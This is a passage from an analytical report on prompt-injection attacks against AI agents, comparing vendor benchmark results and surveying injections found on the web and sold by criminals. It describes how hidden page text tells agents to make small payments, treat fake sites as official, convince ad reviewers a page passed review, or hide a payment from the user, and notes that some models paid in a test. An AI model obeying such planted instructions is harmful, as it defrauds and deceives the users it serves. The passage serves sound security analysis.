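Anthropic used to report one test that came closer to the real threat, a live bug bounty in which people attacked its latest model directly and could adapt to it. The release of Opus 5 attracted the boldest claims about prompt injection, but it came without results from this test. The bounty for that model was still being set up, and Anthropic promised in the card to add them later.

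### Other companies' models on the IPI benchmark

The IPI benchmark makes it possible to compare companies on the same attacks. These are the July results for an attacker with 15 attempts, as reported by Anthropic:

| Model | Company | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
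| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one in 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The reported rate was 20.0%, so Sol's weaknesses also seem to have been concentrated in certain scenarios.

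On the larger September version, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's failures were mainly in computer use, where the rate was 4.1%.

These comparisons call for some caution because Anthropic selected and published them, although Gray Swan ran the tests. Some of the conditions may have favoured Anthropic's competitors, because Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to prompt injection but reached the other models through their public services, which may have had extra protection.

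A more serious problem is that models from the original competitions are at a disadvantage, because contestants tailored their attacks to them. In July, Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't directly comparable for this reason. By September, it reported results only for models that hadn't been targets, which made the comparison fairer but left out some older models.

Results also depend on the version of the benchmark. Opus 5's figure rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks. OpenAI may also have used the expanded benchmark, which would explain why its own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% rather than 20.0%. If so, GPT-6 Astra, at 8.5%, was roughly level with Gemini 3.7 Flash and well behind Fable 5.1.

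Companies' own tests are much harder to compare. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's score for a model released after GPT-5.6 Sol. That score measures resistance on OpenAI's own test, while Anthropic's 2.64% for Fable 5.1 in the browser is the share of red-teamers' attempts that succeeded in a particular product with its safeguards removed. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 100% gives 2.87%, which is close to Anthropic's figure only by coincidence.

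Google DeepMind's swarm study isn't comparable either, because it counted scenarios and asked only for harmless actions.

Each company chooses its own attacker, so a company that tests its models harder will publish worse numbers. Anyone comparing headline figures could conclude that Opus 5, at 90.93%, was far more vulnerable than a competing model tested against a weaker attacker. Such comparisons would give companies an incentive to avoid the most demanding tests, or at least to withhold the results.

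### Opus 5.5 and text that users paste

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published on 22 September, describes the new model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

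Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) found improved resistance to injections through web pages and tools, but a weakness in handling text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the areas where developers may need to adjust for differences from Opus 5.

The IPI benchmark, Shade and the browser test couldn't have revealed this decline, because all three put the attack in material the agent reads while working. A company could improve on every indirect test and still leave its users more exposed to prompts like the one in Anthropic's February exercise.

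Anthropic has continued to report progress with smaller models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October for quick and repetitive work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews their system card, which again has a section on prompt injection.

### Tests by outsiders

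In a public challenge in 2026, people sent emails to an AI assistant running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it leak a secret. The assistant had explicit rules never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. Willison reports that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts.

All 6,000 attempts had the same target, so they tested one scenario many times. This result would suggest a success rate below about 0.05% only if the attempts had been independent. In Anthropic's computer-use test, without safeguards, the first attack attempt succeeded against the same model 17.8% of the time. The challenge is good evidence that a well-instructed email assistant can withstand many amateur attacks, but it provides little evidence about an agent with other tools.

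Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training was making injection much harder, which matched what he had seen elsewhere. He still wouldn't recommend a production system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Security companies have also built harder tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on real ones. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. The company sells AI security services, so it benefits from showing that models remain vulnerable. However, its tasks are closer to the work companies want agents to do than tests that use a single malicious email.

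Results for auto mode contrast most sharply with Anthropic's own figures. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Willison noted that Anthropic was putting a lot of faith in auto mode.

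Rehberger's percentage is imprecise because the sample was small, and it measures one attack rather than the average risk. But an average of zero over 72 scenarios doesn't rule out a risk from an attack that none of them included. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the report. Its system card of 1 September, published about a week later, still described auto mode as its strongest set of safeguards.

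## Injected instructions found on the public web and in criminal use

Rehberger and the firms that test Claude attack agents to get them fixed. Criminals want money or data, and there is much less evidence about what they do. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, described one of the best-documented cases in July 2026, in which two groups of websites contained hidden text addressed to AI agents.

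### Fake sites that asked agents for money

The first site posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software. Its owner had filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for the software or for help installing it. An agent trying to fix a programming error could find the page the same way. In hidden text, the owner told the agent that the error came from a missing licence and that paying about $3, by card or cryptocurrency, would fix it. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake licence key.

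This is a real example of what Shapira and colleagues called task-aligned injection, because the payment looks like a step in the user's task. The site also targeted people, since a developer who opened it in an ordinary browser saw the same request for money.

Zscaler doesn't explain how it found this site. It found others through the attacker's GitHub account, where ten repositories linked to similar pages. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the pages requested small payments for things such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the sums low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, the attacker chose the sums to get around a system-level defence. But this is Banker's guess, and a low price might also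 persuade human developers to pay without much thought.

The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, using a web address similar to the real one. Hidden text instructed AI models to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. This could deceive people who ask an assistant for a login page instead of typing the address themselves.

### Whether any agent paid

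There is no public evidence that an agent paid. Ethereum transactions are public, so Zscaler could see that the attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams. Its records don't show whether any agent paid by card.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, says the campaigns caused financial losses. The OECD labels this summary AI-generated, and nothing in Zscaler's post supports the claim.

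Zscaler did show that some models would have paid. It built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a test environment with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact", but they come from a test of its own agent. It doesn't say how many times it ran each model.

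None of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site when they were also given the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

### How common injections are on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how often injected instructions appear on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles. Injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

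Further examples from two search engines for internet servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table shows the apparent purposes of the injections. The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
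| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most injected instructions on the public web aren't criminal in any ordinary sense. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators had added about 80% of the injections, and visitors' comments accounted for under 2%. The most common template asks the model for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class it as offensive, but it usually targeted programs collecting text from the site, and many owners probably just wanted to spoil the results. The promotional injections resemble the summary buttons Microsoft found, which also came from real businesses.

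Khodayari and colleagues then gave pages containing 100 different injections to 13 models and asked for a summary. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed them most often, in 8% of runs, when they received only the plain text of the page, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Commercial models followed them 0.6% of the time. Some of the low rates are misleading, because small models often failed to produce any summary when the page's full code was too long for them. The test didn't use complete agents with tools, so it can't show how often these pages would cause a harmful action.

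Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for injected instructions and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, instructions meant to keep AI agents away, and some requests apparently meant to help AI tools write better summaries. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

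Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the differing sizes of the monthly editions.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 post from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, classifies injected instructions found on web pages by the attacker's aim. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The post doesn't give the number of pages behind these percentages. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks work. A single hidden line telling an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical,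 even if agents are very unlikely to obey it.

Unit 42 also classifies 85.2% of the techniques as social engineering. Its category is very broad, covering both crude claims that the model is now in a special developer mode and plausible requests like the one in Radware's email. The figure may therefore only weakly support OpenAI's statement that the most effective attacks increasingly rely on social engineering.

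### What rose fivefold in Check Point's figures

The *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) from Check Point Research, another security company, shows a much steeper increase. Detections of long malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026.

Check Point's products scan prompts on their way to AI systems. Its chart shows the median share of prompts they flagged each month, rather than the number of attacks, with separate lines for short and long payloads. The rate for long payloads approached 1% in May, which implies about 0.2% in March. The rate for short ones barely changed.

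Check Point links long payloads to indirect injection because agents take in whole web pages and documents. The link is reasonable, but a long flagged prompt could also be a direct injection or a jailbreak. Check Point doesn't say how many prompts its figures cover or how many flagged prompts were checked. Some may have been false alarms, since text about prompt injection can look like an attack. Most of the matches in Google's early searches were educational material on the subject, and Unit 42's article starts with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses. Check Point notes that agents' prompts were including more outside content, so its products may have processed more text of this kind.

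Even if every detection was a genuine attack, the figures would show only that attempts increased. Check Point doesn't report how many deceived a model, or whether anyone lost anything. Its report says the pattern is consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat, while Check Point Research's online summary says more cautiously that it is becoming "more operationally relevant". The report also cites the survey by Khodayari and colleagues as evidence that these attacks are now routine, but doesn't mention how rarely models followed the injected instructions.

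### Injection tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The evidence comes from *Notes from Underground*, in which the email security company Proofpoint describes advertisements on closed criminal forums. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for an agent, and subscriptions start at around $150 a month. Criminals also plan to put such instructions in online advertisements.

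The calendar tool exploits the ordinary habit of asking an assistant to summarise the day's meetings. Some calendars add an invitation before the user has accepted it, and the assistant then reads the attacker's text as part of the agenda. In older invitation scams, the victim had to click on a link.

The PDF tool also gets past antivirus programs, though probably without any special effort. Proofpoint uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and none flagged it. Those programs mostly look for malicious code, and the file contained only a sentence addressed to an AI model. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would even read the sentence, given where the tool put it.

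Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental" and has not seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale. It suggests that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. However, Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) mentioned phishing campaigns that used indirect injection in May.

An advertisement for a tool is weak evidence that the tool works. Check Point describes an earlier market for AI models built for crime, such as WormGPT, which criminals came to regard as technically weak. Hackers who broke into WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. Poor tools can evidently attract many buyers, who may then launch many unsuccessful attacks.

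### Signs that attackers respond to defences

The clearest example of an injection built around a defence is a scam page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. Its hidden text targeted an AI advertisement reviewer, whose job is to keep scams away from the public, and tried to convince it that the page had already passed review.

Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on one page, hidden or disguised in different ways and written in several languages. Some text appeared only after a delay, so a quick scan would miss it. In the code, the attacker had labelled the methods as numbered layers. The attacker seems to have tried every known trick at once because they couldn't see which ones worked. Contestants in LLMail-Inject, by contrast, could use feedback to refine a single email. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack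 got past a real advertisement checker.

One of the sites in Zscaler's July list, which sold running shoes, had already appeared in Unit 42's article in March. Its hidden text was worded as an urgent system override, while the fake software site presented the payment as a routine fix. The same attacker seems to have run both sites, but neither company says when the attacker wrote each page. The attacker may have learned to be subtler, or may have used both approaches at the same time.

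Khodayari and colleagues provide some evidence that most website owners don't revise their injections much. They looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. The wording may have changed since then, but it varied little across the survey. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright.

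Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint thought, though, that templates shared between websites suggested organised tools. Some of the templates may come from such tools, but people can also copy a few lines from one another.

Criminals have changed their methods more visibly in jailbreaking. Check Point reports that AI companies kept blocking cleverly worded jailbreaks and banning the accounts that used them. Some attackers then put their instructions in a configuration file that a coding agent loads at the start of every session, so they no longer needed a new trick each time. An attacker who broke into Mexican government agencies did this, and criminal forums now sell ready-made files. These attackers were manipulating their own agents,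 not other people's, but the change shows that criminals will move to a different part of the system when the model becomes harder to jailbreak.

Attackers could use the same files against other people. In 2025 and 2026, Check Point found flaws that let a malicious project run commands or steal access keys when a developer opened it in Claude Code. Anthropic has since fixed these flaws. Self-spreading malware later installed itself in Claude Code and other coding tools on victims' computers. That is criminal use of an agent's trusted files, but it isn't clearly prompt injection, because a setting can run a command directly, without the model following an injected instruction.

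### Attacks that surveys miss and threats that vendors inflate

The public evidence probably understates how well some attackers adapt. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both began by searching for known phrases, which finds crude attacks more easily than subtle ones. Their searches would probably have found the fake DeBank site, which used a standard command to disregard earlier instructions, but could easily have missed an injection that read like software documentation. Radware's email contained few of the usual phrases, and neither survey covered email. Common Crawl omits most social media and pages that require a login, and a website could give its crawler a harmless page while showing the injection only to AI agents.

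Successful attacks are also harder to find than failed ones. Detectors record only the injections they recognise, and a victim may never learn why an agent made a $3 payment, particularly if the attacker instructed the agent not to mention it. A criminal with a reliable technique also has good reason to use it sparingly and keep it off public pages.

Other features of the evidence exaggerate the threat. Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point, Proofpoint and Forcepoint all sell protection, so alarming findings help their business. Their examples also overlap. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists sites from Forcepoint's research, and one of them, which contains a hidden request for a $5,000 payment, is also in Unit 42's article. Adding up the companies' cases would count that site twice. Old tricks are easy to repeat, and one website owner can put the same ineffective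 line on thousands of pages, so the number of injections can grow quickly without more attacks succeeding.

These reports show that people outside laboratories are planting instructions for AI agents, and that a few of them are trying to steal. None identifies a person or company that lost money or data because an agent obeyed an injection on the web. Payment companies and AI developers could more easily find such victims, because they can compare what an agent did with what its user asked for.
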